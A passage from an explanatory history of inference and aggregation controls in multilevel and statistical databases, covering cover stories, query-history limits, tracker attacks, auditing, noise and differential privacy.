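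Hinke and Harry Delugach's AERIE project at the University of Alabama in Huntsville instead required the security officer to name each sensitive target, and a program would then look for ways to infer it. They also wanted the program to have some of the adversary's knowledge, which they split into common knowledge and specialist knowledge.

In one example in IFIP, the target is the existence of a construction project, and the database lists orders for heavy equipment. A specialist knows that a construction project involves digging, carrying and pushing. A backhoe can do all three because it has a bucket for digging and a loader for carrying and pushing. So an order for a backhoe from Bridgeport, California, suggests a construction project there.

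The difficulty was deciding how much evidence was enough. A construction project also has a location, funding and employees, but so do a newspaper and a sports event. Hinke and Delugach considered requiring only half of the typical features, but saw that this would produce absurd results. Their conclusion about Bridgeport is also only a good guess, because someone might want a backhoe to dig drains on a farm.

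The prototype, called Merlin, was much less ambitious than the example. It found second paths in a database's design by using functional dependencies, which are rules that the value in one column determines the value in another. For example, an employee number determines a name. Ashby and colleagues report that the project team recognised that Merlin was missing genuine inferences. Hinke and Delugach had already noted that a search could fail because there was no inference to find, because the tool needed more time, or because finding one required a better tool.

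### The cost of raising labels

Designers usually fixed the problem by raising the label of one item on the path. In the payroll database, they could make EMP-JOB CONFIDENTIAL, but then uncleared staff could no longer look up who does which job. Raising JOB-GRADE would cause trouble if the organisation advertises vacancies with their grades, and raising GRADE-SALARY would be pointless if the pay scale is public. Ashby and colleagues note that law or national policy may require an organisation to publish some data.

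Raising a label can also open a new channel. Suppose the designer classifies EMP-JOB, but an unclassified telephone list gives each employee's section. If everyone in a section does the same job, the list becomes a second path from employees to jobs, and the designer has another relationship to protect. The SRI group therefore wanted to raise labels as little as possible and to rerun DISSECT after each change.

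Hiding a rule instead of the data has its own problems. Jajodia, in Burns, imagines an unclassified number *A* and a SECRET number *B* that must satisfy *A* + *B* < 20. If *A* is 15, anyone who knows the rule knows that *B* is less than 5. The designer could classify either *A* or the rule. But if the rule is secret, the database can't openly reject an unclassified user's entry for breaking it, so the stored data may be wrong. Classifying the rule also doesn't help if people already know it.

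Choosing the best set of labels is also hard. Tzong-An Su studied how to keep as much data available as possible while giving each identifying column a label at least as high as everything it determines, and showed in 1986 that this problem is NP-complete. A program can quickly check whether a proposed set of labels meets the requirements and keeps a given amount of data available, but no known method finds the best set in every case without the work growing explosively. Thirty labels that could each be raised or left alone allow about a billion combinations. This is a worst-case result, and a program may still do well on an ordinary database. The designer could also accept a set of labels that is good enough but hides more data than necessary.

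Where raising a label was impractical, the SRI group suggested a cover story, a false or vague value that LOW users see instead of the real one. Binns shows in IFIP how this can go wrong. The fact that an organisation called XYZ specialises in Russian is CONFIDENTIAL, so its unclassified record says only "Language". The record also gives XYZ's real telephone number, because a false one would be useless and might make people suspicious. An unclassified phone book lists the same number for Smith, and an unclassified education table shows that Smith's subject was Russian. The number in the cover story's record therefore lets a LOW user link XYZ to Smith, whose subject suggests XYZ's specialism.

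Binns also accepted that users might abandon a secure system if the restrictions were too severe. He suggested leaving some paths open and monitoring them while the database was in use.

### What users already know

Outside knowledge, which Denning's closed-world assumption had excluded, was a larger obstacle than any of this. Even a perfect search of the tables would have missed the link between cargo and missions until someone entered it.

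Lipton and Wong had described this difficulty in 1984. One of their examples is a personnel file with the salaries removed. Analysis of similar groups of people shows that the car someone drives is a good guide to their salary, while occupation is a weak one, though it seems more obvious. The designer should therefore hide the car and can leave the occupation visible. A search for second paths would miss this because it examines only the tables, and the connection between car and salary is a fact about people.

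Even a blank can be informative in the same file. Single people mostly live in apartments, and the type of dwelling is secret, so the designer blanks out marital status for anyone who is single. But users know that people are single, married, divorced or widowed, so if nobody in the file appears as single, they can work out that the blanks are the single people. Lipton and Wong recommend also blanking out the least common of the other values, so that a blank could mean either.

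They also prove that relabelling can remove every inference channel, but only if the security manager has a complete list of the data and of every dependency within it. Compiling that list is most of the original problem. They advised security managers to become experts on the people in the database, study similar populations and keep track of what particular users might know. Someone would have to repeat this for each database, since the vendor could not know who would be in it.

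The SRI group preferred to ask the designer, but recognised that the questions could be endless. A database with 200 columns has 19,900 pairs of columns to ask about, and more than 1.3 million groups of three. The group hoped to focus the questions on the most important connections, but in 1992 this was still future work. Even a patient designer can report only the connections they have thought of, and an outsider with different experience may see others.

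Garvey, Lunt and Stickel describe a more modest approach in Burns, using programs that assign a score to each assumption a user would have to make and to each step of reasoning. If a user would need five unlikely pieces of knowledge to reach a secret, the total score is high and the organisation might accept the risk. Designers can use the totals to rank channels, but the ranking is only as good as their guesses about how likely a user is to know each fact.

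Hinke and Delugach point out that if every step in inferring a secret is common knowledge, the only change to the database that might protect it is a cover story.

### Checking only the two ends

In 1994 Donald Marks argued that a database could control some of these inferences without knowing what its users know. In Ashby and colleagues' account of the argument, a user starts from stored LOW data, reasons through any number of outside facts, and arrives at stored HIGH data. The database can't follow the steps in between, but if the reasoning is sound, the HIGH conclusion must be true in the stored data wherever the LOW starting point is. Logicians call this relationship a material implication, and a program can test for it.

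Marks concluded that if the implication fails, no chain of reasoning connects the two, whatever the user knows. If it holds, there may be a chain of reasoning or only a coincidence, and the cautious course is to treat the implication as a threat.

Suppose that cargo is LOW and destination is HIGH, and that all ten flights carrying snow chains went to the same secret base. The implication holds, so the program warns the designer. If one of the ten went somewhere else, the implication fails and the program gives no warning. But a user who guesses the secret base for any of these flights will still be right nine times out of ten. The test covers only inferences that are certain, and the SRI group expected uncertain ones to be more common.

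The guarantee also seems weaker when a user knows something about an individual flight. Suppose the exception left in March, the database doesn't hold dates, and someone at the airfield saw a certain flight leave with snow chains in June. That person can be sure where it went, even though snow chains don't always imply the base. The designer could include flight numbers in the test to catch this. But each flight number belongs to only one flight and so always implies its destination, which means the program would flag every flight.

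Marks himself stated the other main limit, that the database must hold both ends of the chain. This excludes many of the secrets that aggregation rules were meant to protect, such as the size of an intelligence agency or the plan behind a series of cargo movements, unless someone stores them. Binns thought storing more secrets could improve security for a similar reason. He argued that removing classified facts from a database doesn't stop anyone from inferring them, and leaves the program with nothing to compare the inferences against. For the troop list, the Army would have had to enter its capacity to fight a war in a form that a program could compare with the records of individual units.

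## Could a database stop a user from assembling the pieces?

Once an owner had declared a combination of facts sensitive, the database had to keep it from users who were allowed to read the individual facts. Ordinary labels were enough for data association, but cardinal aggregation was much harder. The controls researchers proposed for it tended to interfere with people's work, and most could not stop a patient user or a group of users working together.

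### Giving the link its own table

In the earlier example of a company's employees and salaries, both lists are LOW and only the link showing who earns what is HIGH. A designer would normally put names and salaries in one table. Ashby and colleagues report that Dorothy Denning and Teresa Lunt had both proposed solving this by splitting the table and storing the link separately.

| Table | Contents | Label |
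|---|---|---|
| EMPLOYEE | Employee number and name | LOW |
| PAY | Pay code and salary | LOW |
| EMPLOYEE-PAY | Employee number and pay code | HIGH |

A LOW user can see that Smith works for the company and that pay code 7 means $60,000, but can't tell whether Smith is on pay code 7. A HIGH user can combine the three tables, and the system labels the result HIGH because a result's label has to dominate the labels of all its sources.

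This control doesn't need a record of a user's earlier queries. Two LOW users who share their results gain nothing, because neither has seen any part of the link. The open tables may still allow some inferences, for instance if one salary is very large and everyone knows who runs the company, but a designer can look for such cases in advance.

Ashby and colleagues use a simpler version for their fictional Acme company. They move the salaries to a second table and give that whole table the higher label. This hides the amounts as well as the link, which does little harm if other staff have no use for a bare list of salaries. In a database without labels, the security officer can use ordinary permissions to let only payroll staff open the table. Ashby and colleagues think this may be good enough in some cases, though anyone who can read the table can copy it for someone else.

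T. Y. Lin worked out a method for collections of several different items. In one example, the owner declares four collections sensitive: {A, B, C}, {A, C, F}, {D, F, Y, Z} and {E, F, G, H}. Labelling A and F HIGH is enough to protect all four, because each contains at least one of them, and the other eight items can stay LOW. Labelling C instead of A would work equally well. The owner could also do the reverse and leave only A and F LOW, if people needed those two most.

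The method is much less useful for a telephone book, where any large enough set of entries is sensitive and no entry matters more than another. If the book has 1,000 entries and any set of more than 300 is HIGH, the owner would have to label 700 entries HIGH to stop anyone from collecting 301 LOW ones.

### Dividing the telephone book

Ashby and colleagues use the same numbers to illustrate a suggestion of Lunt's. The designer divides the 1,000 entries into ten blocks of 100, and the security officer lets each user open three blocks, so no user can read more than 300 entries.

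But two users with different blocks can read 600 entries between them, and four can cover the whole book. The officer could prevent this by giving everyone the same three blocks, but then nobody could look up the other 700 people. Labelling seven of the blocks HIGH would have the same effect.

The rule also stops people from doing ordinary work. A user who needs one entry from each of four blocks can't get all four, although the same user may read 300 entries from three blocks. If the entries that someone needs are scattered at random, each has a 30 per cent chance of being in that person's blocks, and the chance that five entries all are is about one in 400.

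Ashby and colleagues add that the blocks are hard to manage if the data or the number of users changes quickly. If the agency hires 50 people and spreads their entries evenly, each block grows to 105 entries and three blocks together exceed the limit. They also point out that the permissions don't stop a user from passing entries on.

Another approach was to limit each query. A designer can give users a few stored queries, called views, and no other access to the data. One view might return totals, and another might return no more than 20 entries at a time. An ordinary view keeps no record of earlier queries, so a user could still copy the whole book with 50 queries. Totals can also reveal restricted data. Computer scientists studying statistical databases had described trackers, which are sets of permitted queries whose answers can be combined to get the answer to a forbidden query.

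In 1988 Wilson proposed labelling the views themselves. A view that returns a large part of a collection would carry the collection's label, so a LOW user couldn't run it. Any query a user wrote from scratch would count as HIGH until someone reviewed the answer. Ashby and colleagues thought this could work where people rarely need to write their own queries. They warned that a user could still build up a collection from small views, and that a label on a view might draw attention to the collection's sensitivity.

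An owner could also start with every entry HIGH and release entries one at a time on request. Ashby and colleagues compare this to ringing an organisation's switchboard, where the operator will give one number to a caller who knows an employee's name and where they work, but won't hand over the whole phone book. A reviewer can notice how much one person is asking for and whether they seem to need it. This becomes unworkable with many requests, and avoiding such manual work was one reason for having a database.

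### Keeping a history of queries

To stop a user from collecting entries in small batches, a database must keep a record of what the user has already received. Decades later, developers of language models tried a similar approach using request histories.

One early attempt was LOCK Data Views (LDV), which Honeywell engineers discussed at the 1989 workshop that Lunt organised. LDV was to run on LOCK, a secure system designed for the top grade, A1. LOCK could force an operation through a fixed sequence of programs, each with access only to certain types of data. The LDV team put its aggregation rules into this sequence.

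According to Ashby and colleagues, an LDV aggregation rule labels a collection without changing the labels of its members. After the database has assembled an answer, and before the user receives it, LDV checks its history files for the files LOW users have already read. If the new answer would complete a sensitive collection, LDV can raise the label of the answer or of the file it came from. In the earlier example of the circuit outages, a technician might read the first few reports as usual and then find the next one labeled HIGH.

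Raising the label of a whole file seems a blunt response, because it hides the file from every LOW user, including those who have read nothing else.

Bhavani Thuraisingham and others at MITRE built a constraint processor and added it to Allbase, a commercial database from Hewlett-Packard. The processor changes queries before the database answers them, using a set of written security rules, the records the user has already fetched, and any outside knowledge that someone has entered. Suppose a rule classifies a flight's destination and cargo as HIGH when a user has both. If a LOW user who has already fetched the destinations asks for everything about the flights, the processor could drop the cargo from the query.

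Checking every rule during every query could slow the database down, so MITRE wrote a second program to apply some of the rules earlier, by labelling records as they entered the database. This program couldn't apply rules that depend on what a user has already fetched, because those can only be checked during a query.

### Counting what each user has seen

Ashby and colleagues reported that it had seemed impossible to track everything a particular user had seen. In 1994, Motro and colleagues claimed that their scheme could do this accurately and efficiently.

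The owner first defines each secret as a view, such as "everyone who works in Building 1", and sets a threshold *T* for the number of its records that any one user may see. The database keeps a separate count *D* for each user of the records already disclosed. When a query would disclose *M* further records, the database refuses it if

*D* + *M* > *T*.

Records that the user has already seen don't add to *M*. Suppose the threshold is 300 and a user has seen 280 records. The user asks for 50 records, 35 of which they have already seen. The other 15 bring the count to 295, so the user gets the answer. If the user then asks for ten new records, the count would reach 305, so the database refuses the whole query.

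The database keeps the accounts short by storing descriptions of what each user has seen, such as "everyone in Division B", instead of a list of names. It also checks whether different descriptions refer to the same people. If everyone in Division A works in Building 1, a query about the division uses up the allowance for the building.

This was a clear improvement on fixed blocks. A user can choose any 300 entries, so someone who needs five entries from five parts of the book can have them. The scheme doesn't help the owner pick the threshold.

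The 1994 version also covered only attacks made with one query at a time, as Marks, Motro and Jajodia explained in 1996 in *Enhancing the Controlled Disclosure of Sensitive Information*. Their example is a telephone book of ten people, in which the secret is that Jones and Helmick work in Room 307 of Building 1.

A user could ask for the names and telephone numbers of everyone in Building 1, and then of everyone in a Room 307 in any building. Only Jones and Helmick appear in both answers. The user could also ask for the names of everyone in Building 1 and then of those in its Rooms 305 and 455, which again leaves Jones and Helmick. The original scheme counted a query only if it covered all three columns in the definition of the secret (name, building and room). The list for Building 1 left out the room and the list for Room 307 left out the building, so neither counted. The query about Rooms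 305 and 455 didn't count either, because it excluded the people in Room 307.

In the revised scheme, a query counts toward the threshold if it returns the column that identifies each person and might include someone covered by the secret. Asking who works in Building 1 now counts as two records, for Jones and Helmick, even though the answer doesn't include anyone's room. If the threshold is one, the database rejects the query.

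Marks and colleagues argue that this stops every attack made by queries alone. A user who wants to pick out a set of people can either add those who qualify or start with everyone and remove those who don't. Either way, the user needs names identifying people who might belong to the set, and the database counts those names. They acknowledge that inference from other knowledge may still be possible.

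The revision makes the controls stricter for everyone else. A fire warden who asks for a list of people in Building 1 might be refused because of a secret about one room. If the organisation has to publish that list anyway, the second attack works again. The proposed remedy is to extend the secret from Room 307 to the whole building, which also restricts queries about who works in its other rooms.

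The paper lists several other limits. The scheme works only on a database with a single table. It handles conditions such as "room equals 307", but not "salary below $75,000" unless someone breaks the range into individual values. It also assumes that the data doesn't change, so an organisation that deletes a record after a user has seen it would need another rule for that user's account. Because each user has a separate account, a group can still pool what its members have seen.

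### Cover stories

Many of these controls refuse a request or leave a gap in the data, and a user can infer from either that something is being hidden. A companion volume to the survey by Ashby and colleagues gives the example of Flight 007, which is carrying alien spacecraft debris from Roswell to Area 51. The cargo is TOP-SECRET, but ground staff with SECRET clearances need to know the flight's origin and destination, and they may learn the load's weight or even watch it being loaded. If the cargo entry is blank, they are likely to wonder why. The database therefore stores a second record of the flight, labelled SECRET, which lists the cargo as weather balloon debris.

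SeaView's designers called this arrangement polyinstantiation, because the database keeps several versions of the same record at different levels. It also solves a problem with updates. Suppose a SECRET user tries to add a flight that already has a TOP-SECRET record. If the database overwrites the record, the user destroys data they can't see. If it rejects the entry, the user learns that a hidden record exists. Polyinstantiation treats the label as part of what identifies a record, so the database can accept the new entry and keep the old one.

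With polyinstantiation, users with different clearances can get different answers to the same question, and sometimes no answer is completely right. If Flight 007 is diverted and a SECRET clerk corrects the destination, only the SECRET record changes. It now has the right destination but a false cargo, while the TOP-SECRET record has the right cargo but an out-of-date destination. The companion volume describes polyinstantiation as contentious for this reason, and because it makes the database harder to use and administer. The designers accepted these drawbacks because they could not fully enforce both secrecy and consistency across levels.

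Cover stories suit a secret about a particular flight better than they suit a telephone book, because people need the real numbers.

### The Chinese Wall

The Chinese Wall policy, which Brewer and Nash described for financial firms in 1989, also depends on what a user has already seen. An analyst with inside knowledge of one company may not advise its competitors, but may advise companies in other businesses and use general market information.

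Suppose a firm's clients include two airlines and a brewery. A new analyst may open any of these three clients' files. After opening one airline's file, the analyst can no longer open the other airline's, but can still open the brewery's.

Some people regarded this as an aggregation problem, since the firm is trying to keep any one person from seeing both sets of information. Ashby and colleagues disagreed, because the policy does not treat the two airlines' files as more sensitive together than apart. They compared it to a system of separate compartments in which each person can be cleared for only one compartment and chooses it by opening the first file.

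The distinction seems right as a matter of definition, though a firm might reasonably consider two airlines' plans more dangerous together than separately. In practice, it may matter more that the Chinese Wall policy is easier to write. The firm knows which of its clients compete, and one file is enough to trigger the rule, so nobody has to decide how many records are too many.

### Collusion, slow collection and late detection

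A per-user count can't prevent collusion. With a threshold of 300, four people can collect all 1,000 entries while each stays within the limit, and one person with four accounts can do the same. Ashby and colleagues write that collusion is difficult to counter and that methods based on query histories do not address it.

A database could keep one shared count for all LOW users, which would stop a group of them from collecting more than 300 entries. But once LOW users had together seen 300 different entries, none of them could look up a new one. The database would in effect have labelled the other 700 HIGH, and which entries stayed open would depend on who asked first.

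The database also has to keep its query history for a long time. If it deletes records after 90 days, a user can take 300 entries, wait 90 days, and take 300 more, collecting the whole book in about nine months. A longer history prevents this but requires more storage and checking, and Ashby and colleagues thought such systems might be too cumbersome for practical use.

At the 1989 workshop, John Campbell of the National Computer Security Center reported on a secure database that Teradata was developing. According to Lunt's summary, the security features had no measurable effect on performance unless the operator turned on every auditing option, which could make the database up to 50 per cent slower. Campbell planned to investigate storing only summaries of the audit data. Summaries would save time and space, but they might not show whether a user had read 300 different entries or the same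 30 entries ten times.

Many organisations would have had only an audit log that someone read afterwards. Ashby and colleagues write that few tools existed in 1996 to automate this review, and that a security officer typically read the logs by hand on a fixed schedule, long after the event. They doubt that the officer would have the time or the ability to spot anything but an obvious attempt. An officer who looks for people reading 50 entries in a day will miss someone who reads five a day and has the whole book after 200 working days.

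Unusual behaviour is also an uncertain sign. A clerk updating the telephone book has a good reason to read all of it, while an adversary who wants to know about one small unit may need only a page. Ashby and colleagues count deterrence as a benefit of auditing, since some users may hold back if they think they could be caught. When the officer finds that someone has collected too much, the usual response is to restructure the database or add another control, which may prevent the next attempt but can't recover the entries already collected.

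## What did statisticians learn about combining harmless answers?

Statistical offices had a version of this problem in which anyone could ask for totals and averages, but outsiders were not supposed to see individual records or learn a fact about any one person. The Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius called managing this risk "statistical disclosure control". Census offices had long done it by checking tables before publishing them. In the 1970s, when people began to query databases from terminals and choose which groups to get statistics on, computer scientists looked for a check that a program could apply to each query.

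### A salary found by subtraction

The obvious check was to refuse queries about very small groups. Suppose a database covers 100 staff and refuses any query about fewer than 5 people. Only one of them is a woman physicist, so the database refuses when a user asks for the total pay of women physicists. The user then asks two other questions.

| Query | People | Total salary |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 20 | 1,250,000 |
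| Women who are not physicists | 19 | 1,170,000 |
| Difference | 1 | 80,000 |

The database answers both queries because each covers far more than 5 people, and the difference between the answers is the woman physicist's salary. The two queries form a tracker. Very large groups are just as risky, since a user could subtract the total for 99 people from the total for 100. The database therefore also has to refuse queries about more than 95 people.

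Jan Schlorer, of the University of Ulm, described this kind of tracker in 1975. The user must already know enough about the target to single them out, and must build a new tracker for each target. Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed in *The Tracker* (1979) that one tracker can work for everyone in the database.

Let *q*(*C*) be the total for a group *C* that is too small to query, and let *T* be some larger group. Then

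*q*(*C*) = *q*(*C* or *T*) + *q*(*C* or not *T*) − *q*(everyone).

Together, the first two queries on the right count the members of *C* twice and everyone else once. Subtracting the total for everyone leaves the total for *C*. The user can't query the total for everyone directly, but can get it by adding the totals for *T* and for everyone outside *T*.

In the example, "women" can be *T*. Suppose the 80 men earn 5,000,000 in total, bringing the total for all staff to 6,250,000. The user wants the salary of the only librarian but doesn't know whether the librarian is a man or a woman. The total for people who are librarians or women is 1,295,000, and for people who are librarians or men it is 5,000,000. Together these exceed the total for all staff by 45,000, which is the librarian's salary.

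If the database has *n* records and refuses groups smaller than *k* or larger than *n* − *k*, any group with between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* members will work as *T*, which here means any group of 10 to 90 people. Such a group must exist if the database has at least 4*k* records and they fall into at least 2*k* + 1 distinguishable classes, so eleven different job titles would be enough here.

Raising *k* doesn't help much. No single group can serve as a general tracker once *k* exceeds a quarter of the records, but a pair of groups can until *k* exceeds a third. To rule out both with 100 staff, the owner would have to refuse every query about fewer than 34 people, including any about the 20 women. Denning and colleagues note that even then, a tracker for one particular person usually exists.

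Trackers also seemed easy to find. Schlorer had found that ten or fewer characteristics singled out 98 of 100 randomly chosen records in a medical database. A user who knows ten characteristics of a patient has at most 1,024 combinations to try. Schlorer also calculated that if every category is equally common, often more than 99 per cent of possible groups work as general trackers, so a user could probably guess one. Nobody had yet made a definitive study of real databases, but the 1979 paper concludes that "compromise is straightforward and cheap". A database can't give exact statistics for any group a user chooses and also keep every individual's data completely secret.

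Sometimes a running total reveals private information without anyone designing queries to extract it. *What is Aggregate?* (2021), a chapter of course notes, describes a hypothetical employer who can see how many members of the company's health plan have lupus. The count is 417 one day and 418 the next. If only one person joined the plan in between, the employer learns that this person has lupus.

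### Limiting the overlap between queries

Trackers work because they query nearly identical groups. The group of all women and the group of women who are not physicists share 19 people. In *Secure Databases* (1979), Dobkin, Jones and Lipton asked how much limiting this overlap would protect a database.

In their model, a user may ask for the sum of any *k* values, and no two queries may have more than *r* people in common. The database has *n* records, and the user already knows *l* of the values. Let *S*(*n*, *k*, *r*, *l*) be the smallest number of queries that is enough to reveal one more value. Then

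*S*(*n*, *k*, *r*, *l*) ≥ 1 + (*k* − (*l* + 1)) / *r*.

The proof is a counting argument. To isolate one person's value, the user must cancel out every other unknown value, and a value can cancel only if it appears in at least two queries. The first query covers *k* people. The user already knows the values of at most *l* of them, and one may be the target, so at least *k* − (*l* + 1) must appear again. Each later query can include at most *r* people from the first.

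One of the paper's examples concerns nine contributors to political parties. The three in the sugar business gave $120,000 in total, and the three in the Northeast gave $90,000. Two people belong to both groups. A user who already knows that the third Northeast contributor gave $60,000 can work out that the other two gave $30,000 between them, and therefore that the third sugar contributor gave $90,000. Here *k* is 3, *r* is 2 and *l* is 1. The bound is 1.5, so a user needs at least two queries, and two are enough here.

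The bound is higher when groups are large and the overlap is small. If every query covers 20 people, no two queries share more than one person, and the user knows nothing beforehand, the user needs at least 20 queries, so a limit of 19 per user would prevent this kind of attack. If the database had fewer than 210 records, the attack would fail however many queries the user made, because the user would run out of new people to ask about. Dobkin and colleagues took this as evidence that limits on overlap and on the number of queries can protect a database.

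Statistical work often depends on queries about overlapping groups. Denning and Schlorer, in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (1983), point out that a researcher who wants the total salary of all employees will usually want the totals for men and for women as well. Every group of employees overlaps with the full set, so under a limit on overlap, answering the first query would rule out most others. They concluded that this control was of no practical interest.

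A looser limit would leave the database more useful but hardly protect it. If an owner lets groups of 20 share up to 10 people, the bound falls to 2.9, which guarantees only that a user needs at least three queries to succeed. The database also has to keep every user's past queries and compare each new one with all of them. Two users can still get around the limit by pooling their answers, as they could with the per-user counts in multilevel databases.

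### What a refusal gives away

Auditing uses the query history more precisely than refusing queries that overlap. The database works out whether the new answer, combined with earlier ones, would reveal someone's value. In 1982, Francis Chin and Gultekin Ozsoyoglu published a method called the audit expert, which does this for sums.

Each total a user receives is an equation. Suppose a user knows the total for persons 1 and 2, the total for persons 3 and 4, the total for 1, 3 and 5, and the total for 2, 4 and 5. Adding the last two totals and subtracting the first two leaves twice the value for person 5. No two of these queries share more than one person, so a limit on overlap could miss the problem. A method called the audit expert keeps a table with a column for each person and a row for each independent equation. If a new query would let the user combine rows to isolate one person's value,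 the database refuses it.

This method allows many more queries than a limit on overlap does. A user can have the total for all staff and the total for women, because subtracting one from the other gives only the total for men. But the audit expert blocks only exact disclosure. It may release the combined salary of two people, and either of them can subtract their own pay to learn the other's. Updating the table also takes time that grows with the square of the number of records, so the method suited small databases.

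A less obvious weakness of auditing is that users can also learn from refusals. A user who is refused the total pay of women physicists in the staff database learns that there are fewer than five of them. That may not matter, but users can work out exact values from other refusals.

Suppose a user asks for the highest salary among Smith, Jones and Davis, and the database returns 90,000. The user then asks for the highest salary among Smith and Jones. If that is also 90,000, the database can safely return it, because either Smith or Jones could be the one who earns it. If it is lower, an answer would reveal that Davis earns 90,000, so an auditing program refuses the query. But the user can work out that the program refuses only when Davis earns more than the other two, so the refusal also reveals that Davis earns 90,000.

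Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, proposed a remedy in which the program decides whether to refuse a new query based only on that query and the earlier queries and answers, without using the new query's true answer. The user already has everything the program uses and could work out the decision without asking, so the user learns nothing new from a refusal.

In the salary example, the program would refuse the second query whatever the true answer was, because some possible answers are dangerous. This protects Davis, but the program would also refuse when Smith or Jones earns 90,000 and the answer would have been safe.

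The audit expert for sums seems to avoid the problem, at least if salaries could be any number. Its table records who was in each query but not what anyone earns, so its refusals can't depend on the salaries. Maximums are harder because whether an answer is dangerous depends on the data. A later paper, *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat*, covers databases that answer a mix of sums, maximums, minimums and other statistics.

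Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, describe offline auditing, which looks for a breach in a finished set of answers. Online auditing has to decide whether to answer each new query as it arrives. The online auditor that revealed Davis's salary ran an offline auditor before each answer and refused to answer if it found a breach.

### The methods compared in 1989

*Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases* (Adam and Wortmann, 1989) compared the methods proposed by the late 1980s on security, cost, how much useful information they left, and how well they held up against users with outside knowledge. Some methods refused queries or withheld figures, while others added random errors, called noise, to the data or the answers.

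| Method | What it does | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Size limit | Refuses very small and very large groups | Trackers defeat it |
| Overlap limit | Refuses groups too similar to earlier ones | Blocks most useful statistics |
| Auditing | Refuses answers that would complete a deduction | Slow on large databases; allows partial disclosure |
| Partitioning | Answers only about fixed groups of two or more | Can lose more than half the information |
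| Cell suppression | Leaves out risky figures in a table, and others that would reveal them | Unsuited to data that keeps changing |
| Noise in the data | Changes the stored values before anyone queries them | Can distort relationships in the data |
| Noise in the answers | Changes each result or calculates it from a random sample | Gives inconsistent answers; very small groups may remain exposed |

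Methods that added noise were best suited to databases that people queried directly and that changed often. Stanley Warner had devised one of the simplest in 1965 so that people could answer embarrassing survey questions. Applied to a database, it randomly changes some "yes" answers to "no" and some "no" answers to "yes". A user who finds a "yes" beside someone's name can't be sure it is true, but can still estimate the total.

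Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a certain disease, and the database reverses each patient's entry with 20 per cent probability. On average, 80 of the 100 true cases and 180 of the other 900 patients are then recorded as "yes", for a total of 260. A user who knows the 20 per cent figure can subtract the 200 that would appear if nobody had the disease and divide by 0.6, which gives 100. In any one version of the data, the estimate will typically be off by about 21 patients.

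Adam and Wortmann concluded that users could not defeat this method, but it covered only one confidential yes-or-no attribute. For numbers such as salaries, Norman Matloff had shown in 1986 that adding noise can weaken the apparent connection between two attributes. For example, if the noise added to employees' years of experience varies as much as the years themselves, a researcher could find only half of experience's true effect on pay.

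Adding random errors to a database's answers protects the data only if users can't remove the errors by repeating a question. If the database draws new errors each time, a user can ask the same question 100 times and average the answers, which reduces the typical error to a tenth. The database can prevent this by using the same error each time a question is repeated, but it must also detect when two differently worded questions are equivalent. Denning and Schlorer suggested restricting the query language to make equivalent questions easier to detect. They observed that a more restricted language could let the database release more information overall, because it would need fewer other controls.

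No method did well on every criterion, and none prevented both exact and partial disclosure. Adam and Wortmann recommended combining methods. They agreed with Dalenius that researchers should give up trying to eliminate disclosure, since that might require eliminating statistics. Denning and Schlorer had been somewhat more optimistic in 1983, when they thought that combining a simple size limit, a limit on how finely a table divides people, and a little noise would be acceptable for many applications. But it was still unclear how much noise was enough when users could ask many questions.

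### Rebuilding a database from approximate answers

In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that small errors do not protect a database that answers too many questions. *What is Aggregate?*, which draws on course material by Jonathan Ullman and Adam Smith, presents their result in a simple model.

A database holds *n* people, each with a secret that is either 0 or 1, such as whether they have a disease. The attacker knows who is in the database. For any group the attacker chooses, the database says roughly how many members have a 1, and no answer is off by more than *E*. Suppose the attacker gets an answer for every possible group, and then searches for any list of secrets that would fit all the answers to within *E*. The attacker's list will satisfy

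number of people whose secret is wrong ≤ 4*E*.

With 1,000 people and answers off by up to 10, the attacker gets at least 960 secrets right, compared with about 500 by random guessing.

This is because a list that is wrong about more than 4*E* people must be wrong in the same direction about more than 2*E* of them, for example by giving them a 0 when the truth is 1. The attacker has asked about every group, including exactly those people. The list's count for that group differs from the true count by more than 2*E*. The database's answer is within *E* of the true count, so it is more than *E* away from the list's count, which rules out the list. The attacker doesn't need to know which group this is, and only has to search for a list whose counts are within *E* of every answer.

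An attacker could not ask about every group, because 1,000 people form more groups than there are atoms in the observable universe. But Dinur and Nissim also showed that far fewer groups, chosen at random, are enough if the errors are well below the square root of *n*. In the course notes' version, if a database of a million people answered 20 million random queries, each to within 10, an attacker could almost certainly recover all but about 25,600 of the secrets. A variant of the attack uses linear programming, a standard technique that computers can run efficiently.

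The square root matters because it roughly equals the sampling error a researcher would face anyway if the million people were a random sample of a larger population. So an owner who wants to protect the data with noise too small for researchers to care about also has to limit the number of answers.

Errors large enough to prevent reconstruction of a database may still leave people's secrets exposed. The course notes describe an owner who draws a random fifth of the database and calculates every answer from that sample. An attacker can't reconstruct the full database, because the answers contain no information about the other four fifths, but might still learn the secrets of everyone in the sample. Owners therefore needed a definition of privacy that covered each person, rather than a list of attacks that had failed.

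### Differential privacy

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006. It requires that the results a statistical office publishes be almost equally likely whether or not the office includes any one person's data.

Let *D* and *D*′ be two databases that differ only in one person's record, and let *M* be the random process that turns a database into a published result. Then *M* satisfies differential privacy with a privacy loss of *ε* (the Greek letter epsilon) if, for every such pair and every set *R* of possible results,

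P(*M*(*D*) is in *R*) ≤ eᵋ × P(*M*(*D*′) is in *R*).

If *ε* is 0, the results don't depend on anyone's data and are useless. If *ε* is 0.1, one person's data can make any result at most about 10 per cent more likely. The guarantee holds whatever the reader of the results already knows, so the office doesn't have to list the contents of Dorothy Denning's set KNOWN, which nobody had been able to do.

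If an office publishes one result with a privacy loss of *ε*₁ and another with a loss of *ε*₂, the total loss is at most *ε*₁ + *ε*₂. For example, suppose a program uses Warner's method to report whether Smith has an illness, and its report is correct three times out of four. A "yes" is three times as likely if Smith is ill as if Smith is well, so eᵋ is 3 and *ε* is about 1.1. If the program reports again with new random errors, two "yes" reports are nine times as likely if Smith is ill as if Smith is well, and the total loss is about 2.2.

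| "Yes" reports in a row | Total privacy loss | Reader's belief that Smith is ill, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 75% |
| 2 | 2.2 | 90% |
| 3 | 3.3 | 96% |

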